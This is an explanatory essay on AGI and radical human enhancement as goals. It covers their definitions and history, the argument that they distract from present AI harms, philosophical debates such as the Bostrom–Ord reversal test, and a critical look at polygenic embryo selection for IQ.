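# AGI and human enhancement as goals, and the argument that they distract from present-day technology

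## What AGI and human enhancement mean, and the two questions in dispute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can do. Human enhancement is the use of technology to improve human capacities beyond what health requires. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has made AGI its mission, and many AI researchers elsewhere share the goal. A smaller movement of philosophers, scientists and technologists wants people to be free to enhance themselves far past the present human range. Critics raise two objections to these goals. One is that the goals are confused or not worth reaching. The other is that talk about such futures takes attention from technology that already affects people's lives. The same people often raise both objections, but each needs different evidence, and a person can accept either one without the other.

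### What AGI means

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not meet that definition because it could only play chess. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on future weapons by Gubrud (1997), gives an early list of the kind of work an AGI would do, such as organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane, analysing intelligence data and planning a battle. Gubrud added that such a system need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as it could replace a human brain in the job.

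The charter's definition is stricter than the broad one in requiring AGI to outperform humans. A system that matched an ordinary office worker at every mental task but surpassed no one would meet the broad definition but not the charter's. The charter also leaves open whether AGI must be able to do economically valuable physical work, such as plumbing. OpenAI has not always used the same definition. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning economically valuable work or autonomy. These differences matter whenever someone announces that AGI is near, and they are separate from researchers' attempts to define intelligence formally.

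Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. The mathematician I. J. Good described such a system in the 1960s under the name "ultraintelligent machine". Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes his definition: a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Businesspeople now mention AGI and superintelligence together, as stages on one road. At the White House launch of the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, told Donald Trump that AGI would arrive within his term and that artificial superintelligence would follow, as Hendrix (2025) recounts in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*

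Some engineers use "superintelligence" for something much less ambitious. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) want to build "domain-specific superintelligence", meaning a small model that beats humans in a single field such as medicine or law. Such a model would not meet Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

### What enhancement and transhumanism mean

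Whether a technology enhances a person or treats them depends on the person's health. An implant that restores lost hearing is treatment, while one that let a person with normal hearing hear ultrasound would be enhancement. Some cases are harder to classify. A drug that slowed normal forgetting in a healthy seventy-year-old could count as either.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made a modest attempt at enhancement in 1998, when he implanted in his body a radio-frequency identification device he had designed. He writes in Terasem Movement's *The Journal of Geoethical Nanotechnology* (2007) that this won him the title of the world's first "human cyborg". Such a chip does little more than identify the person carrying it to a nearby scanner, so it counts as enhancement only in a limited sense. Advocates put their hopes in more powerful technologies. The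 editors of the book series that includes Dunér's *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* list genetic engineering, information technology, regenerative medicine, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules).

Radical enhancement extends a capacity far beyond the present human range. The standard example is an indefinitely long life. Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits, and also the movement that holds this view. In *Transhumanism* (2022), the anthropologist Abou Farman argues that the movement's core claim is about the mind. Transhumanists, he says, think a mind is fundamentally information, so a computer could in principle have one. He notes that some writers distinguish "carbon-based" transhumanism, which would improve living bodies, from a "silicon-based" kind, which looks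 to minds in machines. The silicon-based kind overlaps with the pursuit of AGI.

### Where the two aims came from

The ambition behind AGI is as old as the field of AI, though the name is newer. In August 1955 four researchers applied for money to bring ten men to Dartmouth College for two months the following summer. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) set out the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The group wanted to find out how machines could use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen team could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a single summer. The plan did not limit the machine to one kind of task. Two of OpenAI's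 founders later quoted this conjecture as the founding vision of the field when explaining their company's purpose (Brockman and Sutskever, *The OpenAI Mission*).

The term "artificial general intelligence" appears in Gubrud's 1997 paper, but it spread through a later book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who edited the book with Cassio Pennachin, tells the story in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002 they needed a title, and "real AI" seemed too controversial. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI", but this implied that everyone else's work was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used the phrase for a thesis about whether machines have minds. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "artificial general intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel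 did most to popularise the term but was never entirely happy with it, and his early doubts included one of the main objections to AGI as a goal. He points out that no real intelligence is totally general, since every system solves some kinds of problem better than others, and that nobody has a completely clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

OpenAI adopted its charter in 2018. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published *Our principles*, which repeats the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but gives more space to the danger that a few companies will control superintelligence. heise online summed this up in the headline of *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) as less AGI and more about power. Only the emphasis changed, because the mission sentence still includes AGI.

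Transhumanists like to trace their history back much further. Bostrom (2005), one of the movement's philosophers, begins his account by claiming that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species. The name, however, dates from 1957. In an essay called "Transhumanism", the evolutionary biologist Julian Huxley (1957) wrote that humanity could transcend itself as a whole and needed a word for this belief. He defined the word as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Huxley was a eugenicist and elsewhere speculated freely about space travel and reproductive technology, but Farman notes that the essay mentions none of that and asks instead for "techniques of spiritual development".

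Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, brought technology into the idea of human enhancement. In the 1960s he promoted cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that later science will revive them, and in 1972 he began writing about "transhumanity." The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, attracted followers to the idea, and his body was frozen in 2000.

An organised movement took shape in California in the late 1980s. Max More, a British doctoral student in philosophy, arrived there in 1988. He and a colleague who went by Tom Morrow founded a journal and an institute named Extropy (the opposite of entropy). Ten years later the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association. According to Farman, a free-market, anti-government outlook has dominated the Silicon Valley part of the movement, though the sociologist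 James Hughes, who once led the association, has argued for a regulated and socially progressive version.

The two histories overlap in people as well as ideas. Marvin Minsky helped write the Dartmouth proposal, and the byline of his *Virtual Molecular Reality* (1995), a talk on computing and molecular manufacturing, lists him as an adviser to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. Kurzweil spoke at a Foresight conference about merging with machines and becoming "transhuman". Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil's predictions at nanotech conference* reports that a graduate student in the audience told him "this is the most hideous message that has been proposed in human history". In 2007 Goertzel wrote about what AGI could do for "cybernetic immortality" in the Terasem Movement's journal, which published Warwick in a different issue. Bostrom later wrote about the dangers of superintelligence.

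These interests were linked by the idea that a mind is information processing, which a brain or a computer could carry out. If so, work on machine minds is also work on a possible future for human minds. A second link is self-improvement. Gubrud described how machines might help design better machines until progress became too fast for people to follow. He reported the view that humans would then have to take on "some post-human form" or accept domination by their successors. Critics have since based an argument on this overlap. Most prominently, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that transhumanism and six other ideologies, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, drive the pursuit of AGI.

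The two goals overlap only partly, though. Huxley's essay does not mention computers, and OpenAI's charter does not mention altering human beings. A company could want AGI only to automate office work, and a patient could want a longer life without caring whether AGI is ever built.

### Does the aim make sense, and does talk of it distract?

An aim makes sense if it is coherent and worth pursuing. It is coherent if people can say clearly enough what would count as reaching it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, doubts that AGI meets this standard. She told Hendrix that the term has no very concrete meaning and that people in power use it as a story to advance whatever technology they already wanted.

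A coherent goal may still be a bad one. Living for a thousand years is a clear goal, and its critics mostly dispute whether such a life would be good, or fair to everyone else. Similarly, Belova and colleagues understand what AI companies are trying to build. They think the companies have chosen an energy-intensive method, and that a collection of small specialist models could approach the same breadth with much less energy.

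The distraction argument is about where time, money, research and public concern go. Eryk Salvaggio, who also took part in Hendrix's interview, said that faith in AGI often comes "at the expense of a focus on real material needs". Mitchell once worked at a company that made assistive technology for people with disabilities, where the goal was to help the user, and she thinks excitement over AGI pushes that kind of work aside. Whether it does is an empirical question. Answering it would require comparing what people fund, study and regulate with what they would have done otherwise, and two remarks in an interview cannot settle it.

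Mitchell and Salvaggio think both that AGI is badly defined and that the pursuit of it distracts, which is perhaps the commonest position among critics. But other combinations are just as consistent:

- A government adviser believes that AGI is possible and could kill a great many people. She also notices that her department has spent a year on the subject without once checking the software that decides benefit claims. For her the aim is coherent, the danger is real, and talk of it still crowds out other work. (The adviser is imaginary, but nothing in her position is contradictory.)
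- Gubrud also thought AGI possible and dangerous, and he used the danger as a reason to act at once. In 1997 he called for continued nuclear disarmament and a treaty against weapons in orbit, on the ground that states had to settle such matters before the new technologies arrived. Both steps would have been worth taking, on his own account, even if the technologies never came.
- Belova and colleagues reject the race to build one giant general model. They object to its energy use, its poor data and what they see as weak reasoning outside mathematics and coding. Their case would stand if nobody had ever neglected anything because of AGI.

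Building an AGI would answer the charge that the goal is incoherent, but not the charge that pursuing it distracts from present-day technology. Similarly, a survey showing that worry about the future doesn't reduce worry about the present would not make the definition of AGI any clearer.

### The present harms

Critics who say that attention should go to the present usually have a few harms in mind. One is biased decisions. A program that ranks job applicants, sets credit limits or flags benefit claims as suspicious may treat some groups worse than others, and the people affected may never learn why. Another is sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated images or videos that show a real person naked or in a sexual act without consent. A third is fraud, in which criminals use AI to copy a relative's voice or an employer's face and ask for money. AI companies also rely on data work, which includes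 labelling examples and screening disturbing material, and much of it is badly paid.

AI developers do not deny that their products can cause harm short of catastrophe. In the April 2026 principles, Altman promises to minimise "local harms" and "corrosive societal effects" as well as catastrophic ones, but he gives no examples and does not say which takes priority.

Energy and water use is another of these harms. According to Belova and colleagues, answering users' queries now uses more of both than training does, as models have become products with heavy traffic. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps, multiply the computation per query by orders of magnitude. The researchers say the results include local failures of the electricity grid and prohibitive water consumption. This harm relates to AGI differently from the others, because Belova and colleagues attribute it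 to the pursuit of AGI through ever-larger models. It would therefore count against that pursuit even if newspapers and regulators were already giving it their full attention.

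## Human enhancement as an aim: the case for and the case against

People object to radical enhancement for different reasons, and answering one objection often leaves the others unanswered. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, sorts critics' objections into five levels: enhancement on this scale is impossible; it would cost too much and draw resources away from more important work; it would damage society; posthuman lives might be worse than human ones; or posthuman lives might be good, but becoming posthuman would still not benefit a human being. The essay addresses only the last two objections, which concern the value of being posthuman.

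### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

Bostrom calls a being posthuman if it has at least one "general central capacity" far beyond anything a present-day person could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay healthy, active and productive. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, as well as the ability to appreciate things like music and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond appropriately to events and other people. By this definition, a woman as fit at 170 as she was at 25 would be posthuman, even if nothing else about her had changed.

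He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that most people now alive could benefit from becoming posthuman in one of those ways. He grants that other posthuman lives would be horrible, as some human lives are.

Bostrom's case for healthspan relies on what people already do, such as buying cars with airbags, seeing doctors and demanding higher pay for dangerous work. Their stated preferences are less consistent. In one survey, only 27 percent of respondents wanted to live to 100 or longer, yet 64 percent said later in the same survey that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Bostrom suspects that people give the culturally approved answer when the question seems hypothetical and a truer one when it sounds like a practical choice. Another possible explanation is that the list of healthy habits made respondents picture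 a healthier old age.

He gives more weight to the views of old people, who know what old age is like. Among 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 percent would not accept a shorter life in exchange for excellent health. If frail people in their eighties and nineties value their remaining time this much, a twenty-year-old's opinion that ninety years is plenty should not count for much. This is good evidence that a few more healthy years would be worth having, but weaker evidence about a life of several centuries, because nobody has lived one and the patients were not judging one.

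Bostrom makes the same kind of argument about cognition. He observes that gifted musicians usually work harder at their music than people with no ear for it. An extra hundred dollars means little to a millionaire, but extra musical ability does not seem to lose its value for those who already have a lot. So the people best placed to judge high ability want more of it, and it would be odd if further gains stopped being valuable exactly where the human range happens to end. He says this rests on anecdote and personal observation, and admits in a footnote that some people may be gifted because they always wanted to be, in which case their enthusiasm is weaker evidence.

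Emotion is the hardest case, as he acknowledges, because people disagree about what a better emotional life would be. He compares present-day adults to children who cannot see why grown-ups care so much about romantic love. Perhaps humans are missing feelings of comparable worth that their brains cannot produce. But children can learn from adults that romantic love exists, and no one can give adults a similar report about posthuman feelings.

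### Whether technology has always enhanced people

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan and the philosopher John Harris argue that human beings have always used technology to improve themselves, so anyone who accepts the old improvements has no good reason to refuse the new ones. Caplan writes that agriculture, plumbing, clothes and transport "are all attempts by us to transcend our nature."

In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, quotes this remark and rejects it as part of a wider attack on moral debate about technologies that do not exist. He says plumbing did not remove any limit of the human body. People still need water every day, and pipes adapt the world to that need. Technology of this kind also creates new dependencies, which become apparent when the water is cut off.

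Nordmann therefore separates enhancement effects from the removal of limits. Spectacles produce an enhancement effect, since a short-sighted man who takes them off sees as badly as before. Viagra gives a man with limited stamina a few hours of better sexual performance and leaves his body as it was. An indefinitely long life or a new sense would instead remove a limit that every human being has lived with. Nordmann also describes this as the difference between engineering *for* the body and engineering *of* the body, and says that all the technology he knows of is the first kind.

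Vaccines are a somewhat difficult case for Nordmann's distinction. He lists them with spectacles and pacemakers among the technologies that merely produce effects. But a vaccine changes the immune system from within, its protection can last for decades, and it can't be removed. If the test is whether engineers have altered the body or its surroundings, he has misclassified vaccines. His classification holds if the test is whether a human limit has gone, because a vaccinated child resists measles about as well as a child who has recovered from it. He says only that enhancement effects are "typically" temporary, so he can accept a permanent one. His distinction therefore depends on the idea of a limit.

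That idea also accounts for the longer lives people already have. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about thirty years over the twentieth century, while the maximum human lifespan hardly changed. More people now reach ages that a few people always reached. Nordmann credits public health, better food and wealth, which let vulnerable people live longer with the bodies they have.

A harder case is an imaginary daily pill that slows ageing so much that healthy people live to 150, but works only while they keep taking it. Its effect would be as temporary as Viagra's, yet it would take people past a limit no one has ever passed. Nordmann could answer that no such pill exists. He also says that his distinction concerns attitudes to technology, not the size of the change, and separates people who accept vulnerability as a basic condition from those who regard it as an accident that engineers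 should correct. But then two people could take the same pill with different attitudes and fall on different sides of his distinction.

The distinction still defeats Caplan's argument, since approving of plumbing doesn't commit anyone to approving of immortality. But it doesn't show that removing a limit would be bad, which would take an argument about the consequences or about what enhancement does to the people involved.

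### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and fellow philosopher Toby Ord respond to critics who object to enhancement because of its consequences. They suppose that there is a safe and affordable way to raise human intelligence. Many people would still expect bad results, such as boredom, fiercer competition, worse weapons and a wider gap between rich and poor. Bostrom and Ord suspect that much of this pessimism comes from status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs.

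One of their illustrations is a study of California electricity customers, in which most people in two groups preferred the service they already had. Researchers offered customers six combinations of price and reliability, including their current service. Of the customers who had very reliable power, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. In that second group, 58.3 percent chose to keep their less reliable service and 5.8 percent chose the first group's.

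Bostrom and Ord test for status quo bias in the debate on enhancement by reversing the question. Someone who thinks that higher average intelligence would make the world worse should consider whether lower average intelligence would make it better. Almost everyone says no. But a person who gives both answers is claiming that a small change in either direction would make society worse, and so that the present average is at or very near a local peak. This would be surprising, because a curve usually has few peaks and a great many other points. The critic therefore needs a reason for thinking that the present level is one of the peaks. Without one, status quo bias is a likely explanation of the original judgement.

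The critic may well have a reason, and Bostrom and Ord go through four:

- Evolution may already have found the best value. They accept this for the size of the heart relative to the body. They reject it for intelligence, because reading and abstract reasoning matter far more now than on the savanna, food is no longer scarce enough to make a hungry brain a burden, and evolution selects for offspring and not for good lives.
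- Changing over may cost more than it is worth, as the United States might find if it adopted the metric system. They reply that schools would pay the cost of new curricula once and everyone would keep the benefit.
- The change may be risky. They answer that unexpected results can also be good ones. A tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or literature.
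- Morality may require people to benefit only those who exist or will exist anyway, and not to bring better-off people into being. Even so, they say, hardly anyone would think it harmless to make existing people duller with lead paint, so there should be some reason to make them sharper.

The test does not favour every enhancement. If everyone grew four inches taller, clothes, cars and doorways would need changing and no one would gain much, so the present height may be worth keeping. Some critics say intelligence is like height, because a clever child gains an advantage only if other children are less clever. This is true when children compete for a place at Oxford, but a cure for a disease is just as useful if the discoverer's neighbours are also clever.

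Inequality is the more serious worry. If only the rich could buy the treatment, Bostrom and Ord ask, would the world improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead? Few people would say yes, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that the critic must explain why the present ability of the rich is just right. They concede in a footnote that the test works badly for people in the middle, because either raising or lowering an average person's position makes society less equal. The average person is therefore already at a local optimum for equality.

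### The chemical in the water supply

The double reversal test is meant for critics who still object, particularly those who appeal to transition costs. In its scenario, a hazardous chemical that nobody can remove has got into the water and will cause mild brain damage throughout the population. Scientists have developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly the amount the chemical will lower it. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical begins to disappear from the water. Without further action, people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident, because the damage will heal while the effect of the therapy remains.

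| Stage | Effect of poison | Effect of therapy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the accident | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Poison alone | −5 | 0 | 95 |
| Poison and therapy | −5 | +5 | 100 |
| Poison gone | 0 | +5 | 105 |

A government that wanted to stay at 100 would now have to put fresh poison in the water or arrange minor brain surgery for everyone. Bostrom and Ord think this is absurd, and most readers will agree. Anyone who agrees has judged a society at 105 to be better than one at 100. They argue that a society that never suffered the accident could reach 105 by taking the therapy, and that the same outcome should be just as good.

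The story separates two meanings of "the status quo". One is the present value, which is 100, and the other is what happens if nobody interferes, which by the end is 105. A person attached to the present value should want more poison. If they don't, they were probably attached to non-interference. And since they have made an overall judgement about moving from 100 to 105, they have already taken account of new school curricula and unknown social effects.

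The argument is good, but the two situations differ in ways that matter outside the thought experiment. By the time the poison is gone, doctors have observed the therapy for many years. A society deciding today whether to use it for the first time has no such record. Because Bostrom and Ord assume medical safety from the start, the missing record does not weaken their conclusion about the imaginary case, but it does limit how far that conclusion applies to a real product. They also accept that people who think some acts are wrong whatever their results may see a difference between causing a rise in intelligence and allowing one.

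The reversal test also gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, a limit that matters a good deal for transhumanism but appears only in a footnote. A larger change covers a wider range, which is more likely to include a point beyond which further enhancement does harm. A small increase may therefore help even if a large one would go too far, so the test supports modest enhancement better than radical enhancement.

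### Nordmann's answers to the test

Nordmann complains that the reversal test shifts the burden of proof. He says that people who want action on global warming have to show that the danger is real, whereas with cognitive enhancement the sceptics have to justify their doubts about a technology nobody can describe. He compares this to creationists demanding a place in the classroom until biologists can prove evolution beyond all doubt.

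The complaint has force against anyone who uses the test to demand money or attention for enhancement now. It is weaker against the test itself, because Bostrom and Ord put the burden of proof only on people who have already claimed that more intelligence and less intelligence would both be worse. That claim is strong enough that it is fair to ask for a reason. Someone who says "I have no idea what would happen, and I'd rather spend the money on clean water" has not made that claim.

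Nordmann's other, deeper answer is that the test treats a person as a set of separate parameters that an engineer could turn up one at a time, making the strong stronger or the happy happier. He thinks this is a mistake about what human beings are, because their abilities develop together, in a society that gives them a use. He doubts that anyone could say what a better humanity would be as a whole, and wonders whether a crowd of Gandhis and Martin Luther Kings would start fighting one another. On this view, critics of enhancement can hold that people do better when the world around them lets their talents flourish, and that a list of upgraded traits leaves this out. They needn't believe that human nature is fixed or perfect. Nordmann concedes that the double reversal test avoids the charge of offering a choice only between perfection and enhancement, but he thinks it treats people as bundles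 of parameters even more plainly.

He is questioning the curve's assumption that everything except x stays constant. Intelligence may not be at its optimum with all other traits held constant, but any actual way of raising it might also alter sleep, mood or patience. In that case, we would learn little from the shape of the curve for intelligence alone. Bostrom and Ord do discuss such trade-offs when they talk about evolution, and in their water-supply case they ask for an overall judgement of the outcome. But they stipulate that the therapy in that case has no side effects. For a real intervention, somebody would have to find out what else it changed.

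### Giftedness, authorship and the human scale

*In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) places opinions on enhancement along a line from transhumanism to bioconservatism, the view that people should not use technology to modify human nature. Bostrom acknowledges that this is a crude scheme. Three of the best-known objections to pursuing enhancement do not depend on believing that human nature is sacred or fixed.

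In *The Case against Perfection* (2004), the American philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents should accept a child as a gift, not as a product of their plans, and stay open to what they did not ask for. He thinks a parent who picks a child's traits is trying to master something that ought to teach humility. He also fears that enhancement would weaken solidarity. People who know that their talents are partly luck have a reason to share with the less lucky, but talents that someone had chosen and paid for would look more like private achievements. Sandel does not object to medicine that heals the sick.

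The reversal test is little use against Sandel. Bostrom and Ord admit that his view may pass it, because they read him as holding that parents already have too much influence over their children. Sandel does criticise parents who manage every hour of a child's sport and study. The American philosopher Allen Buchanan gives a better reply in *Beyond Humanity?* (2011). He argues that people can want an enhancement without wanting mastery over everything. A couple who would like their daughter to have a stronger immune system may be happy for her to surprise them in every other way. Openness to the unexpected is a virtue, but so is concern for a child's welfare, and the first does not automatically outweigh the second. Buchanan also points out that many improvements, such as literacy, benefit people other than those who have them, so society need not treat one family's gain as another's loss.

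In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers genetic design from the child's point of view. He argues that people whose parents had designed their genes might be unable to see their lives as their own to shape. A daughter can argue with her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she cannot argue with a decision her parents wrote into her genome before she was born, and in this respect she can never stand as their equal. Habermas thinks genetic design contradicts a particular understanding that free and equal citizens have of themselves. This understanding might have been different, and as Nordmann explains, the objection does not rest on an unchanging human essence.

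Habermas objects to another person's intention shaping a child's genes, so pointing out that nobody chooses their genes anyway does not answer him. Buchanan and three colleagues had developed a stronger reply in an earlier book. They distinguish traits that suit a particular career from traits that are useful in almost any life, such as good health or a good memory, which would leave the child with more options. Habermas answers that parents cannot know whether even these traits will benefit the child, because a person who is unable to forget may suffer for it. He is right that no trait helps in every life, but parents face the same uncertainty when they choose a school or a first language, and in those cases it is a reason to choose carefully rather than to do nothing. His argument is stronger against parents who want a violinist than against parents who want a child free of asthma.

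The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement but opposes radical enhancement. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that much of what people value is tied to roughly human abilities. Runners, for example, care about a marathon record because they know how it feels to be tired after twenty miles, and they don't care about a cheetah's speed in the same way. A person whose abilities moved far outside the human range might lose interest in the friendships and projects that had made life worth living, and would gain goods that the original person had no reason to want. Agar also fears that radically enhanced beings might come to have a higher moral status than ordinary people, and so might be entitled to sacrifice them.

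The most helpful reply on personal value is Bostrom and Ord's comparison with growing up. A ten-year-old will abandon nearly all of her present interests and become in many ways a different sort of person, yet no one thinks it bad for her to grow up. Agar can say that a child grows into a world already full of people who will understand her, whereas someone who became posthuman alone would not. A generation that changed together might. On moral status, Buchanan holds that equality works like a threshold. Anyone who can give reasons and respond to them has full moral standing, and being cleverer does not add to it. If he is right, posthumans would owe ordinary people the respect due to equals, though they might not show it.

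### Jones's physical objections

These arguments would matter little if radical enhancement were impossible. The physicist Richard Jones collected his essays on the subject in *Against Transhumanism*, a free 54-page book. He discusses two technologies in which transhumanists have placed great hopes. Molecular nanotechnology, an idea associated with the engineer Eric Drexler, would use molecule-sized machines to manufacture goods or repair cells atom by atom. Mind uploading would copy a person's mind into a computer.

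Jones accepts that molecular machines are possible, since living cells are full of them, but he objects to Drexler's design. Drexler's machines look like ordinary ones made very small, with rigid gears and bearings. In water at that scale, molecules batter every part from all sides, and surfaces that come close tend to stick together. Both effects hinder a rigid mechanism, but proteins make use of them. The battering helps a protein chain find its folded shape, and stickiness holds the parts of a larger structure together. Cells are therefore evidence for soft, wet machinery, not for tiny gears. Jones concludes that Drexler's route will be much harder than its supporters suggest, though he does not claim to have proved that it cannot work.

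Jones's case against uploading also starts from molecules. Engineers can move a program from one computer to another because they designed the hardware so that its fine physical details don't affect the program. The brain wasn't designed that way, and its information processing depends on individual molecules that move and react partly at random. Jones regards this randomness as intrinsic to how the brain works. If he is right, a map of the connections between neurons would leave out a good part of what has to be copied. He is tentative about whether uploading is impossible in principle, but certain that it will not happen for anyone now living.

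In *Review of ‘Against Transhumanism’ by Richard Jones* (2016), Giulio Prisco, then president of the Italian Transhumanist Association, gives a transhumanist reply. He fully agrees that people alive today should not expect to be uploaded, and he finds Jones's predictions more plausible than Kurzweil's. But he sees no barrier to uploading in principle, because the brain is a physical system. If a mind needs a material with particular properties, even quantum ones, he argues, engineers will have to make a material that has them. He expects nanotechnology eventually to combine mechanical designs with methods borrowed from biology, perhaps in the time of his grandchildren or theirs.

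The remaining disagreement is narrow. Prisco shows that Jones's physics does not rule out uploading, but gives no method for it and no reason to expect success within a century. That is enough for someone who values uploading as a distant ideal, but not for a sixty-year-old who hopes to avoid death by uploading.

### What is on offer in 2026: embryo selection

The products that parents can buy are far more modest. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors usually create several embryos and implant one. Companies now analyse each embryo's DNA and calculate polygenic scores, which add up thousands of tiny genetic influences on a trait. Parents can choose the embryo with the highest score. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes one company, Herasight, that screens for height, longevity and IQ as well as health risks. According to CBS News'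 *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, its competitor Nucleus Genomics offers predictions about height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence, and screens for roughly 2,000 hereditary diseases.

In this procedure, the parents choose which of several possible children to have, without altering any embryo. A child who later resented the choice could not complain that she would otherwise have been born with different genes, because a different child would have been born instead. Habermas's objection therefore applies less directly here than to gene editing, but Sandel's applies in full.

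In September 2026 Nucleus announced a new set of models and advertised a difference of 14 IQ points. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that this is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a batch of ten. Parents who did not use the test would not normally end up with the lowest-scoring embryo. The company itself estimates the gain over an average embryo from the same batch at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

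A rough calculation shows where the 7 points come from. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The IQs of full siblings vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of about 10.6 points, if siblings correlate at one half. Nucleus says that its score accounts for 19 percent of the variance in ability between siblings, which means a correlation of √0.19, or about 0.44. Multiplying the three gives

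1.54 × 0.44 × 10.6 ≈ 7 points.

The arithmetic is sound, so the estimate depends on whether the 19 percent figure is right. If the true share were 5 percent, the gain from ten embryos would be about 3.7 points, close to earlier estimates. A 2019 study in the journal *Cell* put the average gain at about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five. Gwern, in *Embryo selection*, calculated a gain of about 3 points for the best of ten with the scores available in 2016, and put the ceiling for this kind of score at about 9 points.

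There are several reasons to doubt that parents would get 7 points. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British research database where "IQ" means a short test of verbal and numerical reasoning. The company then adjusted the result upwards to allow for the test's unreliability, which is standard practice but adds an assumption. Scores also perform worse in people whose ancestry differs from that of the people who supplied the data, as Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* warns.

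Comparisons within families matter most, because the embryos are siblings. A score may do well in the general population partly because people with similar genes tend to share neighbourhoods and incomes, which doesn't help a couple choose between their own embryos. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, a preprint on another recent score, reports that the score explains 16.4 percent of the variance in a reasoning test among unrelated people (95 percent confidence interval 15.1 to 17.9). That interval is narrow, but it doesn't show how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Scores for educational attainment are much less predictive within families. Emily Merchant, writing for UC Davis, puts the variance explained at about 15 percent among unrelated white Americans and about 5 percent among siblings.

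Even a correct average would be a poor guide for any one family. On the figures used above, most of the difference between siblings remains unpredicted, and a randomly chosen embryo from the same parents would have a higher IQ than the selected one about three times in ten. Many couples also have fewer than ten embryos to choose from, since a typical IVF cycle yields about five viable embryos, and the chosen one may not survive implantation.

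A week before Nucleus launched its models, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that the company stop implying it could accurately identify the smartest embryo. Nucleus said it would appeal. Freedom Bunker also reports that in December 2025 the American Society for Reproductive Medicine's committees called polygenic embryo screening unproven and advised against its clinical use. The companies can still sell it in the United States, but Live Science reports that Britain, Germany and France prohibit it, though with loopholes.

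## AGI as an aim: the case for and the case against

People who want AGI mostly want it for what it could produce, such as cures, cheaper goods and discoveries, whereas people who hope to live to 150 want the extra years for their own sake. Hendrix quotes Masayoshi Son, an investor in Stargate, as saying at the project's launch that superintelligence would "solve the issues that mankind would never ever have thought that we could solve". Researchers have given more careful reasons for wanting AGI, and past work in AI offers some evidence on each.

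### Intelligence as a means to other goods

Klotz (2026), an opponent of AGI as an aim, gives one of the clearest statements of the main reason for pursuing it. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire others. Humans evolved on the African savannah but learned to live in tundra and desert by inventing clothes, shelter and farming. They later wiped out smallpox and raised average life expectancy from about 30 years to more than 70. A machine with the same flexibility could in principle work on any intellectual problem, including problems nobody has noticed yet, for which nobody would think to build a special tool.

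Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, argued in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields could fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. He did not think intelligence alone would be enough, because cells take time to grow, trials need patients, and laws or public distrust can delay a treatment that works.

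Measles illustrates how much this concession covers. Doctors have had a cheap and effective vaccine since the 1960s, yet the disease still kills around 100,000 people a year, most of them young children. A cleverer machine might plan deliveries better, but these children die because they lack clinics, live in war zones, or have parents who distrust the vaccine. The argument from the value of intelligence is therefore strong for goods that nobody knows how to produce, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and much weaker for those that people already can produce but fail to share.

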